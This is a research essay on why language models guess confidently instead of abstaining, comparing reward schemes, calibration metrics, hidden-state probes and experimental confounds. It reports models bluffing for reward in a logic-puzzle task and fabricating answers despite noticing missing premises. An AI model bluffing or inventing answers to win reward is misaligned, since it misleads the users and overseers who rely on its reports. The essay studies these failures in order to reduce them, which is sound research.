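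The Chilean students made the opposite mistake to the language models. Each question had five options, so a quarter-point penalty put the answer threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Even under the old rule, skipping a question could not raise a student's expected score. Students who skipped were therefore more cautious than the scoring required, and women more so than men. People's response to a penalty depends on their confidence and attitude to risk as well as on the incentive, so how much they guess under a rule is a poor measure of how much the rule encourages guessing.

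### Would users accept more abstention?

Even if a new test persuaded developers to train more cautious models, users might not want them. People who ask a question usually want an answer, so a product that often says "I don't know" could lose customers to a competitor that always gives one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is unsure. Their proposal lets the level of caution vary, since errors do more harm in some contexts than in others. A model that follows stated rules could guess when a user asks for its best guess and abstain when an error would do serious harm. They concede that users rarely state such a rule, so a model would still need a sensible default. They also note that their scoring leaves out responses that fall between answering and abstaining, such as one that begins "I would guess".

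The results for GPT-5-mini suggest that a model can abstain with very little loss to users. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, the instruction to guess produced about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones. Those extra answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, which may be true in a pub quiz but not for a question about medication.

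Users see a refusal immediately, but they may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. If they prefer the confident answer, developers have a commercial reason to train models to guess, whatever the public tests reward. Models could then keep guessing after the test scoring changes, even if incentives were the main cause of the guessing.

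## Does retraining teach a model to recognise its errors or only to report them?

A new reward can make a model's confidence more accurate in two ways. The model may already have information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so the reward only has to train it to use or report that information. Or the model may lack that information and learn it from the reward, which indicates after every response whether the answer was right. RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness, gives the model many chances to learn this information. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions, which gave the model 640,000 graded answers to learn from.

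The difference matters for the incentive explanation. If a model already had a usable signal of its errors and guessed anyway, something in its earlier training must have stopped it from using the signal, and a binary reward is an obvious candidate. If the model only gained the signal from the 640,000 grades, it had none to suppress before then, and its improvement would be weak evidence about what made it overconfident.

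### Lower confidence or better discrimination?

A lower ECE doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognise its errors, because a model can bring ECE to zero by stating its average accuracy for every answer. Even a fixed formula can produce most of the improvement in ECE. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on trivia questions, using a curve fitted to its past accuracy. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, while AUROC stayed at 0.825.

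A reward can have much the same effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a Qwen2.5-7B agent carried out tasks in a text-based game and stated at each step how likely it was to complete the task. Four rewards for accurate confidence cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the gain came from learning that success was rare. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control rewarded only for using the right format. The agent got better at telling success from failure, but by much less than the fall in ECE suggests.

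Lee and Lee tried to rule out the possibility that training had only changed their model's overall level of confidence. They shuffled the trained model's confidence values at random among its answers, and both ECE and the Brier score got worse, so the values carried information about individual answers. But this doesn't show that training added the information, because shuffling would also worsen the Brier score of an untrained model that tended to be more confident when it was right.

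The change in AUROC is a better guide, and by it the results differ widely. RLCR raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69, a real gain in discrimination. The fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues added before RLCR nearly halved the average ECE of another model, Gemma4-E2B, but raised its AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.74.

### What RLCR's baselines show

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several ways of estimating confidence in the binary-reward model's answers. One was a linear probe, a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally). The table gives AUROC for models trained on HotpotQA.

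| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Binary-reward model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Binary-reward model, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Binary-reward model, token probability | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR model, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The 0.50 shows that the binary-reward model's stated confidence was useless. The model may still have had information about its errors but been unable to report it, because it had never practised stating a number.

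The probe read only the final layer, so its low score of 0.55 doesn't rule out a stronger signal in earlier layers that retraining could have taught the model to report. Xi and colleagues found in two other models that probes worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and that probes nearer the output did worse on new datasets.

The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the binary-reward model's solutions and their grades. Its score of 0.66 shows how well a capable model can learn to predict correctness from the question and the written solution when it is trained on correctness labels. Teaching a model to recognise errors could therefore produce most of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA by itself. The score can't show that the binary-reward model already had this information, because the classifier learned to assess the solutions separately.

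On HotpotQA, however, RLCR's whole gain could in principle come from reporting information already in the token probabilities. Calculating these requires no correctness labels, and their AUROC of 0.72 is slightly above RLCR's. Token probabilities did worse than RLCR elsewhere, scoring 0.60 against 0.68 on the six other tests and 0.52 against 0.67 for models trained and tested on mathematics. In those cases, the model must have learned something new from RLCR or begun reporting a signal that the token probabilities don't reflect.

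Transfer to new tasks is some evidence that retraining only teaches a model to report errors it could already recognise. A model that had learned only the quirks of its training questions, such as what a missing paragraph looks like, should do worse on questions without them. The classifier's score dropped from 0.66 to 0.58 on such questions, while RLCR's barely changed. After training on mathematics, the classifier's score on other subjects fell from 0.78 to 0.55, and RLCR's fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

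I don't think this is decisive, because RLCR could also have taught a skill that transfers. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty before stating a number helps, and that a model whose accuracy keeps changing during training has to keep relearning its confidence. They also suggest that judging an answer can draw on the same internal representations as producing it, which is closer to release, where training teaches the model to report errors it could already recognise. RLCR's AUROC was also measured on a different set of answers from the other rows, since the RLCR model made different mistakes.

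### Information that was there before retraining

Before trying to change what Qwen3-14B said, Xi and colleagues checked whether its hidden state contained information about whether its answer would be right. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer, using 10,000 labelled questions from TriviaQA. On EntityQuestions, a different set of factual questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.81 and 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. The probe needed labels, but it computes only a weighted sum, so most of the information must already have been in the hidden state.

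They then took responses from the finished model, replaced the confidence stated in them, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited responses. The runs in the table differ in where the new confidence values came from.

| Confidence in the training examples | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (finished model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
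| The model's own numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| How often the model gave the same answer | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| The probe's estimate | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The row based on repeated answers is the most informative. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each question and counted how many agreed. Nobody told the model which answers were right, yet its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the information must have come from the model's own output distribution. The probe's estimates worked even better, but they depended indirectly on correctness labels.

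This kind of release may not work in every model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a pre-registered attempt on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave a negative result, and that an unplanned fix then succeeded. The hidden state also doesn't always rank answers better than the model's stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe had a lower ECE (0.044 versus 0.093). A reward could therefore fix that model's overconfidence without improving its recognition of errors.

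### Hard questions or wrong answers?

Xi and colleagues found that their probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer, so "recognising errors" may overstate what these models do. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for a second model. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

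The game-playing agent had the same limitation. Before it had received any feedback from the game, training raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But among attempts at the same task, its confidence at that point distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The agent had learned to identify tasks it would fail, but not to tell when a particular attempt was going wrong. Even this improvement came partly from reporting what it could already recognise, because the untrained agent ranked tasks well (an AUROC of 0.83) once it had taken a step or two.

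A model can decide when to abstain just by knowing which questions are hard, so a reward for "I don't know" could work well without teaching the model to check its answers. But that reward won't help with firm misconceptions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of how Xi and colleagues ordered the choices, every source of confidence they tested, including the probe, gave an average confidence between 65% and 89%.

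### Does internal confidence control abstention?

A signal inside a model may have no effect on its behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) warns that a probe can read an internal state even when that state doesn't predict what the model does. To show that a model uses its confidence, researchers have to change that confidence and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, averaged Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, subtracted the average for questions where the preference was weak, and added the difference to the hidden state on new questions. With no intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Pushing towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

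So the model has an internal state that controls abstention even without retraining. I would be careful about calling that state confidence in the answer. The researchers defined it partly by the probability the model gave to the abstain option, so it's not very surprising that it changed how often the model abstained.

It was also a poor guide to errors. Accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% when the model abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least. The extra answers it gave when it abstained least were therefore right about 51% of the time, not far below the rest. A probe of the hidden state just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A reward that released this signal would change how often the model abstained far more than how well it chose when to abstain.

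Stated confidence has a similar problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning abstention. The models then saw their answers again and chose whether to commit to them or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two.

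The gap could arise even if confidence were the model's best estimate of being right. If a model committed to an answer whenever its confidence passed some cut-off, confidence would predict the decision perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects willingness to stand by an answer, separately from the evidence for it.

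In Gemma 4 31B, linear probes of the hidden state right after the answer predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Correctness should be somewhat harder to predict because, unlike the decision, it also depends on facts outside the model. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden state, which is consistent with separate signals for the decision and for correctness.

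If that is right, a reward for accurate confidence may have to connect the model's stated confidence to evidence it already has, which would partly release an existing ability and partly teach a new one. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may have rewarded caution and style without tying either to correctness, but says the experiments don't identify the cause in training.

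### Probing before and after training

The most direct test is to probe the same model before and after its behaviour changes, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) did for questions with a missing premise. Qwen3-4B flagged the problem in its written reasoning in nearly four out of five cases, yet often made up an answer anyway. The rate of made-up answers fell from 42.7% to 15.2% after two training updates and to 4.5% after ten. Probes fitted before training still detected unanswerable questions afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.955.

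This is the clearest case of release, because the model could already detect the problem and training made it act on that. However, the training used the model's own improved responses instead of a new reward, and noticing a missing premise is easier than noticing that you don't know someone's birthday.

There is also evidence that a binary reward can leave an error signal intact. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that a model's arithmetic accuracy improved during such training, while probes' ability to detect reasoning errors stayed about the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with post-trained ones and found that the internal direction marking true statements was very similar in both, while the direction for refusing differed. Both results are consistent with a model that keeps information about its errors but changes how it uses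 that information, though neither shows that the model would have reported its errors under another reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B layer by layer before and after training it to state calibrated confidence. The late layers, which turn the hidden state into a confidence statement, changed most, and the model began to state low confidence in its wrong answers without lowering its confidence everywhere. That looks like better reporting rather than better recognition, though the model learned the new mapping from correctness labels.

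When a probe fitted before retraining stops working, the signal may have moved rather than disappeared. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning lost accuracy as training went on, while probes refitted at each step lost less.

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model with a binary reward and another with RLCR, then fit new probes to several layers of each. If the probes did equally well in both copies and only the stated confidence differed, RLCR would have taught the model to report a signal it already had. If the probes did better in the RLCR copy, the training would have improved the model's ability to recognise its errors. It would also be useful to test a reward that contains no information about correctness, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used to find out what a model could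 already do in mathematics. If stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones under such a reward, the model could not have learned the difference from the reward.

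## Does a successful correction show what caused the overconfidence?

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Doctors call reasoning from a cure back to a cause *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from that which helps". This reasoning can work when treatments act on different causes. If a patient's chest pain goes away after an antacid but not after nitrates, a standard treatment for angina, the doctor has some reason to suspect the stomach rather than the heart. Relief from a drug that dulls most kinds of pain would be much weaker evidence of the cause.

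Rewarding "I don't know" may reduce guessing without showing that earlier rewards caused it. Besides their ternary reward, Wei and colleagues tried R-Tuning, which uses no reward. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever all 256 were wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 61.4% wrong before training, 12.9% after the ternary reward and 11.3% after R-Tuning. If the ternary reward's success proved that rewards had caused the guessing, R-Tuning's success would equally prove that fine-tuning data had. The model gave nearly twice as many correct answers after the ternary reward as after R-Tuning (18.6% against 9.8%), which makes the ternary reward a better remedy but doesn't show what caused the guessing.

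### Three claims that need different comparisons

An experiment with a new reward might support any of three increasingly strong claims: that the new reward reduces overconfidence, that the old reward increased it, or that the old reward was its main source. It is easy to treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the third.

To show that a new reward helps, researchers have to compare two copies of one model that differ only in the reward used to train them. To show that the old reward did harm, they have to compare a copy trained with it to a copy that had the same amount of training on the same questions, but without the incentive to guess. Researchers usually use the model from before training as the second copy, but that model also lacks practice with the questions and the format. To show that the old reward was the main source of the overconfidence, they also have to measure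 how overconfident the model was before it was trained with any reward that encourages guessing.

Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieved documents show that a correction can work even when the reward it replaces caused only a small part of the problem. Training with the binary reward increased wrong answers by 13 percentage points, while training with the ternary reward left the model with 41 points fewer wrong answers than binary training did, a difference about three times as large. The model already gave more than three quarters as many wrong answers before binary training as after it. Rewards could still have contributed to those earlier errors, because Llama's developers had already put the model through post-training, which may have included rewards that favoured guessing.

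### Raising the stakes for people

Economists have a similar dispute about human errors. People make systematic reasoning errors in laboratory experiments, but sceptics argue that the participants have too little at stake to think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this explanation by varying the stakes for 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions known to produce errors, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. A correct answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

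The higher stakes increased the time students spent on a question by about 40% and barely changed their answers. Accuracy clearly improved only on two trick questions where a wrong answer comes to mind at once, and there by about 10 percentage points, from 38%. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results had expected performance to improve by about 25% on average. (Every student also answered unpaid questions, but always before the paid ones, so the comparison between no pay and some pay is less reliable than the randomised one between the two amounts.)

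This failed treatment is informative because the longer response times show that the students took the stakes seriously. The equivalent check for a language model is whether it ever abstained or stated low confidence during training. A success in Nairobi would also have been informative, because each student answered only two paid questions, so more money could make them try harder but could hardly teach them statistics. Retraining a model changes its incentives and also teaches it, so grades on hundreds of thousands of answers may correct an error that no incentive had caused. The closest equivalent to the Nairobi experiment is therefore telling a finished model about a penalty, which often changes its behaviour less than retraining does.

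Money does seem to affect whether people answer at all. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), making AI advice available nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. Salient payments for accuracy raised that willingness, and AI advice did not reduce their effect. The payments thus countered a problem that came largely from the AI advice, so their success does not show that a lack of payment caused it.

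### How much of the overconfidence came before the binary reward?

The figures that Damani and colleagues published for RLCR's baselines allow a rough attribution for stated confidence. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, ECE is simply the difference between the overall figures:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Mean confidence is then accuracy plus ECE. The table shows this sum for three models before and after training on HotpotQA with the binary reward. Only Qwen2.5-7B was a base model.

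| Starting model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 95% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Six other tests | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% |
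| Qwen3-8B | Six other tests | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 91% → 95% |

On the six unfamiliar tests, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 40 points before training with the binary reward and by 46 points afterwards, so about 87% of the final excess was already there before training. On HotpotQA, the excess shrank from 53 points to 37 even though confidence rose, because accuracy rose by 23 points. A researcher who looked only at ECE would conclude that the binary reward had made the model less overconfident, and would miss the rise in confidence.

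The share also varies between tests. The base model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.00, so all of the 0.09 measured after training appeared with the reward. On the mathematics test MATH-500, ECE rose by 0.12, but about two thirds of that rise came from accuracy falling from 46.8% to 38.6%.

A model that starts at 93% confidence can rise by only 7 points, and training with the binary reward raised it by almost that much. So the calculation shows that most of the excess confidence was there before this training, but it can't show that the reward's effect was weak. In Tan and colleagues' control runs, where the starting model was less confident, average confidence rose by 16 points under a reward for correctness alone.

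A bigger worry is that the two models were prompted differently. Damani and colleagues asked the base model to include a confidence figure in its response. For the model trained with the binary reward, they added a sentence after the finished response asking for a number out of 100. Merely prompting this second model to analyse its uncertainty changed its ECE on the unfamiliar tests by 0.07, slightly more than the 0.06 increase attributed to the reward. The difference in prompts could therefore account for the whole increase, or could hide a larger one.

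The formula can also fail. For the copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with the binary reward, accuracy plus ECE on unfamiliar tests comes to 101.5%, but mean confidence can't exceed 100%. Some of its bins must have been underconfident, so the sum is only an upper limit on mean confidence.

Another set of models supports the main result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training "the root cause of miscalibration", but when asked for a percentage, their base models already had nearly two thirds of the tuned models' ECE. The description fits token probabilities much better, since most of that error appeared only after post-training. Neither calculation measures abstention, which the binary reward nearly eliminated in models that had previously abstained. The share of overconfidence caused by the reward therefore differs between stated percentages, token probabilities and abstention.

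### What else changes along with the reward

A change in prompt or output format is the easiest confound to overlook. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after fine-tuning. But the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while a linear probe produced the fine-tuned models' estimates. The paper acknowledges this difference and explains that an untrained probe would give arbitrary numbers. A fairer control would train models on the same output format with a reward that ignores the stated confidence, as Tan and colleagues did.

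Correctness labels are harder to deal with, because any reward for correct answers supplies them along with the incentive. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) separate the two in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their main task is a logic puzzle in which the model must answer whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. If it answers yes, it gets a fixed reward even without a proof. If it answers no, it gets a larger reward, but only if it also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list. When the conclusion does not follow, the model can therefore bluff for a certain reward or try the honest answer for an uncertain one.

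In the control runs, a lottery replaced the checker and rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as the checker would have at the start of training. Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that an honest attempt was initially worth 5% less than a bluff. All four runs with the checker drifted towards bluffing, then recovered, and ended with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of such puzzles. All four runs with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. The incentive was the same at the start, but training with the checker improved the model's lists. The model's success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which made honest attempts worth more than bluffs.

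Training data can also change the incentive, as it did when Shi and colleagues added unanswerable problems. The algorithm can change it too, since dividing by the standard deviation encourages exaggeration even under a reward that favours honesty. Readers can at least see these confounds in the description of an experiment.

A more subtle problem is that whether a reward appears to help or harm can depend on the measure. With retrieved documents, the binary reward lowered Llama's wrong answers in Wei and colleagues' experiment by 4 percentage points, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3%. But abstentions fell from 7.7% to 0.2%, and the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct, rose from 85% to over 99%.

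Measures of confidence can disagree as badly. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how much several sampled answers to the same question agreed in meaning. This distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones, so post-training seems to have destroyed a useful signal. But training had very little signal to destroy in the stated confidence of the base model that Damani and colleagues used, where the AUROC was already only 0.54.

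The table sets the main experiments against these confounds.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Remaining confound | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: binary or ternary reward | Starting model, data, algorithm | The models had already been through post-training | The ternary reward reduces guessing |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: penalties from 0 to 10 | Starting model, data | Prompts stated the penalty, and some abstentions saved time | Error penalties reduce guessing |
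| Jha and colleagues: different abstention rewards | Starting model, data, algorithm | The prompt asked for abstention when unsure, and no run used a plain binary reward | The abstention reward affects how often a model abstains |
| Damani and colleagues: binary reward or RLCR | Starting model, data, algorithm | Only the RLCR copy practised stating confidence | RLCR improves stated confidence |
| Tan and colleagues: eight rewards | Starting model, prompt, data, algorithm | Post-training came first, and format errors affected accuracy in one series | Scoring confidence reduces overconfidence |
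| Leng and colleagues: original or corrected reward model | Starting model, prompts, algorithm | The corrected reward model had extra training | A biased reward adds some overconfidence |
| Shi and colleagues: with or without unanswerable problems | Starting model, algorithm | Data and the pay for abstaining changed together | Training can restore refusals |
| Huang and colleagues: successive checkpoints | Test questions | Data, objective and amount of training changed together | Post-training as a whole adds near-certain errors |
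| Bereket and Leskovec: with or without division | Starting model, reward, data | The models predicted events and did not answer open questions | The algorithm alone can cause overconfidence |

There is good evidence, some of it very good, that new rewards reduce overconfidence, but weaker evidence that old rewards increased it. None of these experiments establishes the main source of overconfidence, because none follows one model from before it was first trained with a reward until after the correction, using the same prompt and measure throughout.

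### A stronger experiment

A better experiment would start from one base model and vary the reward, the fine-tuning data and the algorithm in every combination. Jha and colleagues ran a small version of this with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on medical questions. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning alone. They fine-tuned others first, using data in which "I don't know" replaced either a random 30% of the answers or the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The table shows how often each copy abstained after training.

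| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Abstention reward −0.5 | Abstention reward −0.25 | Abstention reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| Random answers replaced | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| Answers to missed questions replaced | 4% | 8% | 7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention by 78 points without any fine-tuning and by 3 points after fine-tuning on the missed questions. Someone who had tested only the fine-tuned model (bottom row) would have concluded that the reward hardly matters. The small size of the test can't explain the difference between 7% and 78%. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't always make a model insensitive to the reward, however. On mathematics problems, with the same method, the same change in reward raised Granite's abstention from 44% to 96%.

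Such interactions also make it unclear how much of the overconfidence to attribute to each cause. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning data alone raises wrong answers from 20% to 30%, a binary reward alone does the same, and the two together raise them to 60%. The reward then adds 30 points if the model was first fine-tuned on that data, and 10 if it wasn't. Detecting this difference requires testing the model with neither, with each alone, and with both.

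In the full design, half the copies would learn from ordinary answers and half from answers restricted to what the base model knows. Both sets would need a few examples of "I don't know", so that reinforcement learning has some abstentions to reinforce. Each copy would then train with one of seven rewards: a binary reward, an error penalty of 1, an error penalty of 3, a score for stated confidence, a reward model fitted to human preferences, or one of two lotteries. The first lottery would reward answers at random, at the model's average success rate, and never reward abstentions. This gives the same average incentive to guess as the binary reward, but no information about which answers are right. The second, a neutral lottery, would reward all responses at random, including abstentions, to show what training does without any incentive. With two algorithms and three random seeds, the design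 needs 84 runs, which is realistic for a small model.

Using more than one penalty matters because the theory predicts the penalty at which behaviour should change, as well as the direction of the change. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of prediction on school mathematics with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. The answer threshold implies that a model that knows only its average accuracy should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. Their model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and had almost stopped at about 9. The change came at a somewhat higher penalty than predicted, possibly because accuracy improved during training, but they ran no lottery on this task to check.

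Some copies should also switch rewards halfway through training. If the binary reward causes guessing, guessing should rise after a switch to it and fall after a switch away from it. If guessing didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because earlier training can have lasting effects that make two models behave very differently under the same current reward. In a harder version of the logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. They then switched to a reward that slightly favoured bluffing at the original model's success rate. The model's honesty never fell below 67% in three runs. In copies trained with the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

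Researchers would test every copy with the same prompt before and after each stage, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They would record abstention, stated confidence, token probability and accuracy separately. The following results would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Incentives | A model that often abstains at the start still abstains as often after the binary reward as after the neutral lottery |
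| Preference rewards | The preference reward raises stated confidence no more than the neutral lottery does |
| Imitation | Before reinforcement learning, both sets of fine-tuning data produce the same amount of guessing |
| Inability | Under a higher penalty, the remaining answers become more accurate, even on unfamiliar tasks |
| Training algorithm | Overconfidence is the same with and without division by the standard deviation |
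| Chat format | Stated confidence is the same whether the answer is in the assistant's turn or the user's |

A result against one explanation would apply only to the behaviour that the researchers measured. For instance, a binary reward might eliminate abstention without changing stated confidence. No set of training runs can test the influence of public leaderboards. Testing that would require developers' records of which candidate models they rejected and why.
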